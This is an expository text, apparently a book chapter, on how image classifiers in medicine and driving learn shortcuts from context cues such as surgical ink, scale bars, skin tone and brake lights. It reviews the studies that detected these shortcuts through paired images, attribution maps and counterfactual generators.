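The result may not apply to hip-fracture networks in general, because Badgeley and colleagues used a deliberately simple design. They shrank the X-rays to 299×299 pixels, where a thin fracture line may disappear. They kept a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and trained only a final step on ten summary numbers per image, with just 572 training images that showed a fracture. When they repeated the matching on test results from a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues had trained in Australia, the AUC stayed at 0.99. That network cropped the image to the hip joint and processed it at 1024×1024 pixels. It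 had about twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures. However, the Australian data had fewer variables available for matching, so this test was less strict. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that cropping may have reduced the influence of cues outside the body, but cropping can't remove a cue that runs through the whole image, as Dhont's experiment with blanked X-rays illustrates.

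Even a correct prediction can mislead a doctor if it comes from such variables. Suppose a network raises its score because the image shows signs of an emergency patient who fell. A doctor who knows about the fall and adjusts the score for it then counts the same fact twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image network's score with the patient's traits as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, while a model that learned from the image and the traits together reached 0.86. This loss is small, but a real doctor might make a larger or smaller error.

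Matching needs records that the largest public X-ray collections do not include, so few outside researchers could repeat the test on their own models. Badgeley and colleagues had hospital records for their images. In 2019 they used those records, without attribution maps, to find the dependence in their own research network before anyone had used the network on patients.

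## Tests of medical products already on sale

Researchers outside a company usually can't see a product's training images or the numbers inside its network. But they can test for shortcuts by giving the product two pictures that differ in only one respect and comparing its scores. Dermatologists in Heidelberg did this with software that scores photographs of moles for melanoma, a type of skin cancer.

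### Surgical ink beside a mole

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. They sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical dye, so training photographs may show ink around melanomas more often than around harmless moles.

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and her team tested whether skin markings misled a classifier that was already approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. Between August and November 2018, the team photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink on the skin. They also cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink.

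The published results are percentages. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it correctly clears. Converted into counts, they look like this:

| Photographs of the 130 lesions | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
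| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, from 17 to 58, while correct alarms rose only from 22 to 23. Melanomas are much rarer in most clinics than in this sample. If a clinic examined 1,000 moles and 20 were melanomas, the same error rates would produce about 156 false alarms without ink and about 531 if every mole had ink beside it.

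The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The 23 melanomas and 107 moles form 2,461 melanoma-mole pairs, and the AUCs imply that the mole scored higher than the melanoma in about 76 pairs without ink and about 192 with it. The ink tended to raise the scores of both moles and melanomas, so most pairs stayed in the right order, but 41 more moles scored above the alarm threshold. Reporting only the AUC would have made the fault look minor.

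The paired photographs established the fault. Each mole had the same diagnosis in both pictures, so the disease could not explain a change in its score. The team already suspected ink before computing any heatmap. Their gradient maps, of the kind that Simonyan and colleagues introduced, then indicated that the blue markings were associated with the extra false alarms. The maps were useful as confirmation because two photographs of the same mole can also differ slightly in focus or lighting. They could not have shown how many moles the ink had moved across the threshold.

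Cropping helped more than the removal of ink can explain. The cropped photographs led to 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for photographs that never had any ink. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame. Either change might have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. If removing the skin helped, the classifier was relying on context even in the photographs without ink.

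The team suspected that the melanoma images used in training had contained more ink, and advised doctors to avoid markings in photographs meant for such software. The classifier was already approved when they tested it, so doctors could have been using it on inked skin before anyone published the problem.

### Scale bars

Many dermoscopic photographs contain a scale bar, a small ruler that shows the size of the lesion. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested how these bars affect Moleanalyzer pro, a product of the German company FotoFinder. They used images of 130 lesions, of which 107 were harmless moles and 23 were melanomas. They made six altered sets by digitally adding scale bars from different manufacturers, for a total of 910 images including the unaltered set. Adding the bars digitally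 gives a more controlled comparison than photographing a mole twice, because only the bar changes.

Without a scale bar, the software flagged 20 of the 23 melanomas and 13 of the 107 harmless moles. Four of the six bars reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, which meant it flagged between 60 and 107 of the harmless moles. It flagged at most 22 melanomas with any bar, so it missed at least one even when it flagged every harmless mole. The AUC fell significantly with only two of the bars, to 0.848 and 0.520, and the lower is close to chance.

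Two of the scale bars caused no significant loss of specificity, and an auditor who had tested only one of those two would have concluded that scale bars were safe. Researchers who want to rule out a cue therefore have to test the forms in which it occurs in practice. A clinic that buys a new lens may introduce another form.

Winkler and colleagues recommended avoiding scale bars in images meant for the software unless someone had taken specific measures against their effect. Like the ink finding, this result came from comparing scores on matched pictures after the product had reached the market.

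### What the manufacturer tells doctors

FotoFinder includes the scale-bar test in a list of scientific studies of its AI. The company's clearest response to cues of this kind is in its instructions. In an October 2021 manual for a phone app that gets its scores from the Moleanalyzer pro algorithms, FotoFinder (2021) told doctors not to request a score if the skin had tattoos or "paint markings of any kind" within 30 mm of the lesion. This rule covers surgical ink. It may be a response to the 2019 study, but a manual from before the study may have contained the same rule.

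In the June 2024 manual for Moleanalyzer pro, FotoFinder (2024) rules out using the score for lesions on hairy skin or near contaminations or markings such as tattoos. The list does not mention scale bars, although the manual also describes a lens with a scaled glass tube, which leaves a scale in the picture, and explains how to measure with it. The company asks doctors to treat the score with reservations if they have calibrated an image manually, but that note doesn't mention the scale either. FotoFinder may have retrained the network so that scale bars no longer affect it, which would make a warning unnecessary. Repeating the 2021 test on the current version would show whether scale bars still affect the score.

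The company expects that some doctors won't follow the instructions. Its February 2025 manual for the phone app lists as a foreseeable misuse a physician requesting a score for an image that doesn't meet the requirements, for instance because of body hair or a visible tattoo (FotoFinder, 2025). Doctors also have a practical reason to break the rule on ink, since the moles they have marked are often the ones they are most worried about.

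The product also has its own attribution map, a heatmap that shows the most influential areas in red and the least influential in blue. FotoFinder describes it as a way to see whether interfering factors in the image affect the result. The map is available only to doctors who obtain the score online, not to those who use the offline version. Ink and scale bars are localised cues, so the map could plausibly reveal them, but it would not show what the score would have been without them. To learn that, the doctor would have to clean the skin and take another photograph, repeating the Heidelberg experiment on one patient.

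### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

The Heidelberg dermatologists tested cues that they already suspected. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, looked for cues that nobody had named in advance. They posted the study as a preprint in May 2023, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December. Alex DeGrave had also led the audit of COVID-19 detectors. The new study covered five classifiers, of which only the two apps count as deployed:

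| Classifier | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | Smartphone app for the general public | Product offered to consumers |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app for the general public | Product offered to consumers |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier, a later version of which received European approval | Research model |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, with the same training images | Research model |
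| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller reproduction of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition | Research model |

The team could test only the networks it could obtain. ModelDerm's developers declined to share their latest version because of commercial plans, so the team tested a predecessor of the approved product. The developers of other high-profile classifiers also declined to release their complete networks. The team extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files.

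Extracting the networks let the team run all five under the same conditions, but without the rest of each app. Smart Skin Cancer Detection, for example, asks the user to draw a box around the lesion, then stretches the contents to fit a square. The team cropped the centre of each photograph instead. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those from the team's reconstruction of the app's procedure, so the findings apply closely, though not exactly, to what a user would see.

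#### How the team made and judged the image pairs

For each classifier, the team trained a generative model, a network that produces images, to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's score changes. The generator G receives a photograph x and a target c, a whole number from 0 to 9. The classifier f gives a score between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant). Training pushes the generator towards two conditions:

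f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05

G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x

Under the first condition, a target of 0 should produce an image that scores about 0.05, and a target of 9 should produce one that scores about 0.95. The second condition applies when c is the band that contains the original photograph's score. If the generator changes the photograph to suit another target c′ and then changes the result back to suit c, it should approximately recover the original. This makes the generator less likely to replace the lesion with a different one. Another network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make that difficult.

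The balance between these aims affects what people can see in the result. "Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration", which introduced the original technique, suggested a weight of 100 for recovering the photograph. DeGrave's team lowered it to 3 so that the changes would be visible while the images still resembled the originals.

They also corrected a weakness in the discriminator, which originally compared generated "malignant" images with real photographs that the classifier had scored as malignant. If those photographs often contained a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even if they didn't affect the classifier's score. The new discriminator compares generated images with real photographs regardless of their score, so the generator is less likely to change features that don't affect the score. The generated X-rays in the 2021 COVID-19 study had a similar weakness.

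The team trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image collection. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopic images and the other had 889 ordinary photographs. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card. For each reference photograph, the generator produced a benign and a malignant version. The team kept only pairs whose images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws.

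The final set used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs, each altered for all five classifiers, which makes 960 pairs. Two dermatologists judged the pairs independently, in shuffled order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was the malignant one. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference they noticed in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs but still allowed new entries. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

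#### What the dermatologists saw

All five classifiers used some of the signs that dermatologists use. The most common was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which usually moved the score towards malignant, as it should. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion or to an irregular network of pigment.

Other differences lay in the surrounding skin or in the photograph as a whole:

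- Scanoma and ModelDerm tended to give more benign scores when the surrounding skin had more visible grooves. In one case, Scanoma wrongly flagged a harmless lesion partly because the skin around it lacked them.
- A pinker background, which probably reflects lighting or the camera's colour balance, lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's. The dermatologists noted this difference in as many as 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for the competition-style classifier.
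- Hair around the lesion usually accompanied the benign version in dermoscopic images but could accompany the malignant version in ordinary photographs.
- Darker surrounding skin consistently accompanied the malignant version in ordinary photographs, especially for the competition-style classifier, whose developers had trained it only on images of light skin.

The last finding may mean that some classifiers give higher scores to people with darker skin. However, the generator can't separate skin tone from dim lighting, and the team considered both explanations worrying. FotoFinder trained its algorithm on skin types I to III of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and tells doctors not to use the score on type IV or higher.

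A count of how often dermatologists noticed a difference doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score. To test one attribute directly, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount, using a formula instead of a generative model, and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. A different phone or lamp could therefore change Scanoma's answer about the same mole.

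The team could not check most of the other attributes this way because no reliable tool can, for example, add or remove skin grooves without altering anything else. The evidence for those attributes depends on the generator changing only what matters to the classifier, which the safeguards make more likely but don't guarantee.

Agreement with dermatologists was also a poor guide to accuracy. Of all the classifiers, Scanoma most often matched the dermatologists' choice of the more malignant image, but others were better at identifying melanomas. Someone who trusted a model because its reasons looked medically sensible would therefore have chosen a less accurate one.

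#### Why heatmaps suit skin lesions poorly

Attribution maps score places in an image, so they are poorly suited to the many signs that overlap within a mole, or to a pink tint that covers the whole photograph. DeGrave and colleagues think heatmaps would probably not have revealed most of the attributes they found. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that maps are sufficient for many purposes but that dermatology is different because its signs appear as textures and tones.

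This judgement is well founded, but the team did not test it by giving a separate group of dermatologists heatmaps of the same classifiers and counting what they found. The counterfactual method also provides little information about features that rarely appear in the chosen images, so it could miss a stripe of surgical ink beside a few moles, although a heatmap of one of those moles might highlight the stripe. It also relies on two dermatologists, who can report only differences they can see and describe, while a network may respond to patterns that people don't notice.

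The audit tested the two apps only after they were available to the public. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior co-author, calls such apps concerning because consumers don't know what they are getting. She suggests that a classifier could associate hair with melanoma if its training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin, and that an audit would let developers correct this before release. The US FDA (2026) has since defined a category for skin-lesion software with its own safety requirements, but it covers software for physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer, not for consumers.

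### Accuracy in clinics

A poor result in a real clinic can be a reason to look for shortcuts, but it can't identify one. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a product on lesions from primary care clinics in two Australian cities. Its AUC was 0.602 in Townsville and 0.615 on the Gold Coast, and its overall accuracy was 56.6%. A positive result multiplied the odds that a lesion was malignant by 1.4, and a negative result multiplied them by 0.7. If a doctor had estimated a 10% risk of malignancy, a positive result would raise it to about 13% and a negative result would lower it to about 7%, but neither change is likely to affect what the doctor does.

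In the Heidelberg ink test, by the same measure, an alarm multiplied the odds by 6.0 without ink and by 1.8 with it. The Australian result can't be attributed to ink or another context cue, because Miller and colleagues measured accuracy, not what the network relied on. They concluded that the classifier needs to improve before clinics use it.

Paired images could help narrow down the cause in such a clinic. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues compare successive dermoscopic photographs of the same lesions, which vary in the small ways that routine photographs do. If a lesion's score changes but the lesion hasn't, the cause must be how the picture was taken. The comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible, so a researcher would still have to vary the lighting, angle and surroundings one at a time.

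### Evidence of harm to patients

The ink test, the scale-bar test and the five-classifier audit all measured scores, not unnecessary operations or late diagnoses.

NICE's *Regulatory information*, part of a November 2022 briefing from the body that advises the health service in England, covers Moleanalyzer pro and three similar products. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, had not reported any safety issues with them, but this is weak reassurance. The MHRA also cautioned that the CE markings of three of the four products, including Moleanalyzer pro, might not be sufficient. A CE marking is a manufacturer's label declaring that a product meets European requirements.

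Regulators mostly learn about faults from reports, and harm from a context shortcut would be hard to recognise. Suppose a doctor's ink mark raises the software's score for a harmless mole, and the doctor removes it. The high score wouldn't surprise the doctor, who marked the mole because it already looked suspicious. When the laboratory finds no cancer, nobody has a reason to suspect the software, because doctors often remove moles that turn out to be harmless. A missed melanoma would come to light much later, and by then the user of a phone app may no longer have the photograph.

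The lack of reports is evidence against failures that are both large and obvious, because a clinic would probably notice within days if its scale bar made the software flag every mole. It is much weaker evidence against faults that affect only some patients, or faults in consumer apps, where no doctor sees the score.

Clinics could measure the harm by photographing each mole before and after marking it, scoring both pictures, and counting the harmless moles that doctors removed after only the marked picture triggered an alarm. They would need to keep each photograph with its score, the doctor's decision and the laboratory result. Comparing marked moles with different, unmarked moles would mislead, because doctors mark the more suspicious ones.

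## Experiments on scene context in driving models

A pneumonia model should not use a hospital's marker on an X-ray, because the marker is no evidence about the patient's lungs. Cases in driving are rarely that clear, because scene context is often real evidence. In nearly every city, pedestrians mostly walk on pavements and cyclists sit on bicycles. A distant figure only a few dozen pixels tall may be recognisable as a person mainly because it stands on a pavement.

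The scene context that usually helps a model misleads it in unusual scenes, which are often the dangerous ones. A model that needs the pavement to recognise a pedestrian will do worst when someone is in the middle of the road. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman on the open road, away from any crossing. As with chest drains, an external test may not expose the dependence, because streets elsewhere have pavements too. Researchers therefore change or remove the surroundings and measure how much the model's output changes.

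The studies in this section tested NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steered the company's own test car, and research models, which researchers ran on stored images, recorded video, simulators or video games. None tested a system from a car on sale.

### Grid saliency

Many driving systems use semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. An ordinary attribution map explains one score for the whole image, so it gives an engineer little help in finding out why the network labelled a particular figure as a cyclist. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) developed a map for this purpose at Bosch's centre for artificial intelligence, described in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*.

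The user first chooses the pixels to explain, for instance all those that the network labelled "rider". The program replaces everything else in the image with a flat colour, so that the network receives the rider without any surroundings. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original confidence in the label. In symbols:

M* = argmin over M of [ λ · ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁ ]

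x_M = M ∘ x + (1 − M) ∘ x_R

Here x is the image, R marks the chosen pixels, and x_R is the image with everything outside R in the flat colour. The function f gives the network's score for the label at each pixel. M is the map, a coarse grid of numbers between 0 (hidden) and 1 (shown), which the program enlarges to the size of the image. The symbol ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term penalises each part of the surroundings that M shows, with weight λ. The second is the average loss of score inside R. The "max" means that this term penalises lost confidence but doesn't reward confidence above its original level.

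On street scenes, the grid had 16×32 = 512 cells and λ was 0.01. Suppose hiding all the surroundings lowers the average "rider" score by 0.30. The total penalty is then 0.30 with everything hidden and 512 × 0.01 = 5.12 with everything shown. If showing five cells over the bicycle reduces the drop in score to 0.02, the total is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, so the program will select a map that marks only the bicycle. If the network can recognise the rider without any context, the best map is empty.

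Like occlusion, this method measures real changes in the output. But the context it finds is sufficient for the label and may not be necessary. If a bicycle and a cycle lane would each restore the score, the map needs to mark only one of them. It also can't mark context that counts against the label, because the formula counts only recovered confidence. And the network may behave oddly on a street scene in which everything but one figure is a flat colour, because no training image looks like that.

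#### A test with a planted texture

Nobody knows exactly how a network trained on real streets uses context, so Hoyer and colleagues first built datasets with a deliberate shortcut. They placed handwritten digits on grey images of 64×64 pixels, with one texture behind the upper half and another behind the lower half, and trained networks to label each digit's pixels. In each dataset, one texture appeared with every example of a particular digit. That texture never appeared with other digits in the strongly biased datasets, but sometimes did in the weakly biased ones. Pairing each of ten digits with each of five textures gave 50 datasets of each kind.

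To check that the networks had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested them on unbiased images. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. IoU clearly fell for the biased digit, and fell further after training with the strong bias.

They then compared grid saliency with three gradient-based maps that they had adapted to segmentation, partly by measuring how much of the surroundings each map marked. Grid saliency marked much more context for the biased digit than for the others, even when the bias was weak. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not reliably do so. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients as the image goes from black to full brightness, marked about as much context as grid saliency for biased digits,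 but it also marked a lot for unbiased ones, so a user would struggle to choose a threshold for flagging bias.

The other measure was the share of the marked context in the half of the image with the planted texture. It was above 0.9 for grid saliency. For all three gradient methods it was about 0.5, which is what random marking would give.

Grid saliency gave these results on biased images, so an auditor would not need a dataset without the bias, which is hard to obtain for street scenes. But the planted cue was easy to locate because it filled half of the image and the map had only 4×4 cells. The experiment doesn't show that the method would find a small road sign or a diffuse cue such as the light at dusk.

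#### Results on street scenes

Hoyer and colleagues next applied the method to a standard research network and 500 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car. For every object of at least 10,000 pixels, they added up the map's values over each type of image region, such as road, building or bicycle. For comparison, they did the same with a plain band around each object, which shows what is normally nearby.

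The maps for riders concentrated on bicycles, although roads, vegetation and buildings were common in the band. The maps for cars gave less weight to buildings and vegetation and more to road, pavement and other cars. For bicycles, the pavement mattered more than the road. A similar count over correct and incorrect labels, which included smaller regions, showed how the context differed when the network confused riders with other people:

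| True object | Network's label | Share of the map on bicycles | Share on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The pattern suggests that a nearby bicycle pushes the label towards "rider", but the shares alone can't prove it. If a parked car hides a rider's bicycle, the network may well output "person", and little of the map will fall on the bicycle because little of it is visible. The table would look the same if the network had ignored a visible bicycle.

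The maps can be compared more closely in images where the network gave one object two labels. In one, it labelled the arms, head and shoulders of a pedestrian with a pushchair as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The map for the "rider" part highlighted the arms and the pushchair's handles, which resemble a bicycle's, while the map for the "person" part highlighted neither. More direct evidence comes from a photograph in a general collection, in which the network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When the researchers removed the surroundings, it labelled the cow correctly.

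### Removing objects from the scene

An alternative is to delete one object and check whether the model labels its neighbours differently. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) automatically cut objects out along their hand-drawn outlines and used a neural network to fill each hole with plausible background. They tested a research segmentation network on ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes that includes streets. For each pair of object types, they measured the share of images in which removing one changed the other's IoU by more than a fixed threshold.

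Removing a plant changed the labelling of its pot in 50% of the images that contained both. The researchers considered this harmless, since a pot without its plant looks like a rubbish bin. Removing a car changed the labelling of the road in 21% of images and of the pavement in 22%. They considered this undesirable and potentially catastrophic for a self-driving car, because a road is still a road when it is empty. The percentages alone don't distinguish the harmless case from the dangerous one, so people had to make that judgement.

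The filled-in patch might itself disturb the network. Shetty and colleagues reply that removal affected only a few specific pairs of objects, whereas clumsy editing should have affected all of them. The count does include changes for the better, because it uses the size of the change and not its direction. They therefore also compared unedited photographs with and without cars, and repeated the comparison after retraining the network on images from which they had removed objects:

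| Unedited test images | Road IoU | Pavement IoU | Road IoU after retraining | Pavement IoU after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 258 with a car | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 149 without a car | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.46 |

After retraining, removing an object affected the model's segmentation of the road in 9% of images, down from 21%, and of the pavement in 14%, down from 22%. But the pavement's IoU was still 0.19 lower in photographs without cars than in those with cars, compared with 0.27 lower before retraining. Part of that gap may not come from the shortcut, since places without cars also differ in other ways. As with the digitally added scale bars, the edited images are better evidence of cause than the unedited ones.

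Object removal requires an outline of every object and, like occlusion, can miss a cue that is duplicated elsewhere in the image, such as one car in a row of parked cars. Shetty and colleagues also didn't remove large background regions such as road and sky, which are difficult to fill in convincingly. Their results therefore don't show how much the label "pedestrian" depends on the ground beneath the person.

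#### The right region with the wrong label

A network can outline an object well but still mislabel it. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured how often context causes this error. They used images of birds on land or water, and of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, so the study concerns segmentation in general, not driving. They trained research networks on datasets where 50% or 95% of the objects appeared in their usual setting, then tested them on a balanced mix.

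In the bird experiments, they sorted the true bird pixels into three groups: correct, labelled as the other kind of bird, and missed as background. With a common network design and the usual training objective, the share labelled as the wrong bird rose from 5.7% to 12.6% as the link between bird and setting strengthened, while the share missed as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. Most of the added errors therefore came from confusing the two kinds of bird, not from missing the bird's outline. Three alternative training methods, including one that replaced patches of background, left the share labelled as the wrong bird at 11.7%.

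Hoyer's pushchair example shows the same fault on a street. It could matter in traffic because motion-prediction software would assign a higher speed to a cyclist than to a pedestrian. A test that only checked whether the system had detected a person would not reveal the fault.

Achara and colleagues also propose a warning score that needs no correct labels. The score is the entropy of the network's probabilities for the two possible classes, which is highest (0.69) when the probabilities are equal and about 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. Images with high scores contained more of the errors. But the score is low whenever the network is confident, so it will miss a shortcut that makes the network confidently wrong.

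### Maps for networks that steer

Some networks compute a steering command directly from the camera image, without first labelling objects. NVIDIA's PilotNet learned to do this from road images paired with a human driver's steering. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) mapped which parts of the image influenced PilotNet, partly to build trust in the system.

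The program averages the channels in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers to get one grid per layer. It enlarges the last layer's grid to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. A region is bright if the channels respond strongly to it at every level. The calculation doesn't include PilotNet's last three layers, which turn the responses into a steering command. Two networks that differed only in those layers would have identical maps for the same image, even if one steered left and the other right.

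The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. On a street without lane lines they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the side of the road, but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. Bojarski and colleagues present the highlighted features as the cues a human driver would use, but this is a judgement of plausibility. Parked cars, for example, are a reasonable guide to the edge of the road only when they are parked along it.

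The team also tested whether the highlighted regions influenced the steering. In 200 images, they shifted only the highlighted regions plus a 30-pixel margin, then only the rest, then the whole image. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering command nearly as much as shifting everything, and shifting the rest had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the maps were broadly right about what influenced PilotNet's steering. It is weaker evidence about any single cue, because all the highlighted regions moved together and a median over 200 images can hide occasional cases where the network used something else.

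NVIDIA reported road tests with PilotNet, and the test car's computer could produce attribution maps as the car drove. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) still describes PilotNet as "a research software system".

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested each highlighted region separately, a step missing from the work on PilotNet's maps. Their network has an attention layer that gives each of 200 image cells a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network multiplies its features by them before computing the steering command, so the map they form is part of the calculation.

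A second program grouped the bright areas into clusters, blanked them one at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. In two collections of recorded driving, 62% and 58% of the clusters had no real effect, and the program deleted them from the map. Most of the regions marked were therefore irrelevant, even though the map came from the network's own calculation. Kim and Canny call these regions "spurious", but they are faults in the map, not shortcuts. This filter would keep a shortcut because it affects the output.

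The attention layer caused little loss of accuracy. The three collections together held about 16 hours of video. The average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with the layer and 2.54 without it on the first collection, 1.18 to 1.25 with and 1.27 without on the second, and 4.15 to 4.19 with and 4.12 without on the third. Most of the video showed motorways in clear daylight, so the study provides little evidence about crowded streets.

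### Imitation and the brake light

PilotNet and Kim and Canny's network learn by imitation, which creates a kind of shortcut that a medical classifier doesn't face. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains it with a thought experiment that people sometimes retell as a test on a real car. A camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings can learn to brake when the light is on. Braking turns the light on, so a car that waits for the light never starts to brake.

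A normal test on recordings of human drivers would miss this shortcut. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. A program that repeats the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, which is 2 frames out of 600. It is therefore 99.7% accurate, even on recordings held back from training, because a human turned on the dashboard brake light in those too. When the program drives, its own actions control the light, and the light stays off.

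The experiments used simple control tasks and video games. De Haan and colleagues gave one version of each program the previous action as an additional input, which in the games was a small number on the screen. In Pong, this version predicted the expert's moves better on held-back recordings and then played worse. They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past path:

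| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

With more information, the model scored better on the test but drove worse. The collision figures vary a lot between runs (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), but all three driving measures worsened.

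An attribution map might reveal a localised cue, such as a dashboard light, if an engineer looked at the right moment. It would be much less useful for a diffuse cue, such as changes in the scene between frames that let the network infer the previous action.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network on many random subsets of its inputs, then letting it act with different subsets and keeping the subset that gives the best results. This took tens of attempts on the simple control tasks, and on Pong the network performed as well as one that never had the extra number. A car on a public road can't safely learn by trying out bad subsets, and the researchers had tested their method only in simplified settings.

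The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a study of robot control, lists its later forms, such as driving networks that learn to predict from the speedometer that a stopped car will stay stopped. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. The general remedy, having an expert label the situations the network gets into, is expensive.

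### Equally accurate models with different explanations

If engineers examine and approve a driving model's explanations, their approval may not apply to the next version, even if that version is just as accurate. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained many research models on the same 2,131 recorded driving scenes to predict what the car did and identify the object that caused it. The models' input was a description of the scene (how far apart objects were, how they moved) instead of pixels.

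The team trained 100 decision-tree models, all within 2% of one another in performance, and 116 neural networks, of which they kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best. For each scene, they used SHAP to rank the 40 or so input features by importance in each model, then computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models give the same ranking and 0 if the rankings don't agree at all. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks, and rose to 0.40 and 0.14 when the models had identified the right object.

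These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because W also counts the order of features that hardly matter. The models agreed much better on the few most important features. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since a person on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road are both good reasons to stop. But the study can't distinguish good alternative reasons from shortcuts, and neither could an engineer who compared only accuracy. Developers therefore have to repeat an audit of attribution maps whenever they retrain the model.

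### Vision-language models and the language shortcut

Since about 2023, researchers have built driving models on vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. These models can explain their decisions in words, which looks like an alternative to attribution maps. They can also take a new kind of shortcut, because the wording of a question may suggest the answer. For example, a model could probably answer "Should the driver slow down in the fog?" without using the image.

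Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, tested six open models with 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 street images. The models were general-purpose ones with 2 to 8 billion parameters, without any extra training for driving. On questions about bad weather, the accuracy figures were:

| Model | All questions | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no |
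|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same overall score but behave quite differently. The figures imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 45% of the questions. Moondream answered "yes" to about 64% of them and SmolVLM to about 28%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 55%, only five points below Moondream.

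The team also made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes, so that only the weather changed, and found that the models' answers changed too little. When they replaced the photograph with a blank image, the models still gave confident driving decisions. Rewording a question rarely changed the answers, but on negated questions the models did little better than chance. A model that gives the same answer when "not" is added to a question is probably reacting to the question's topic.

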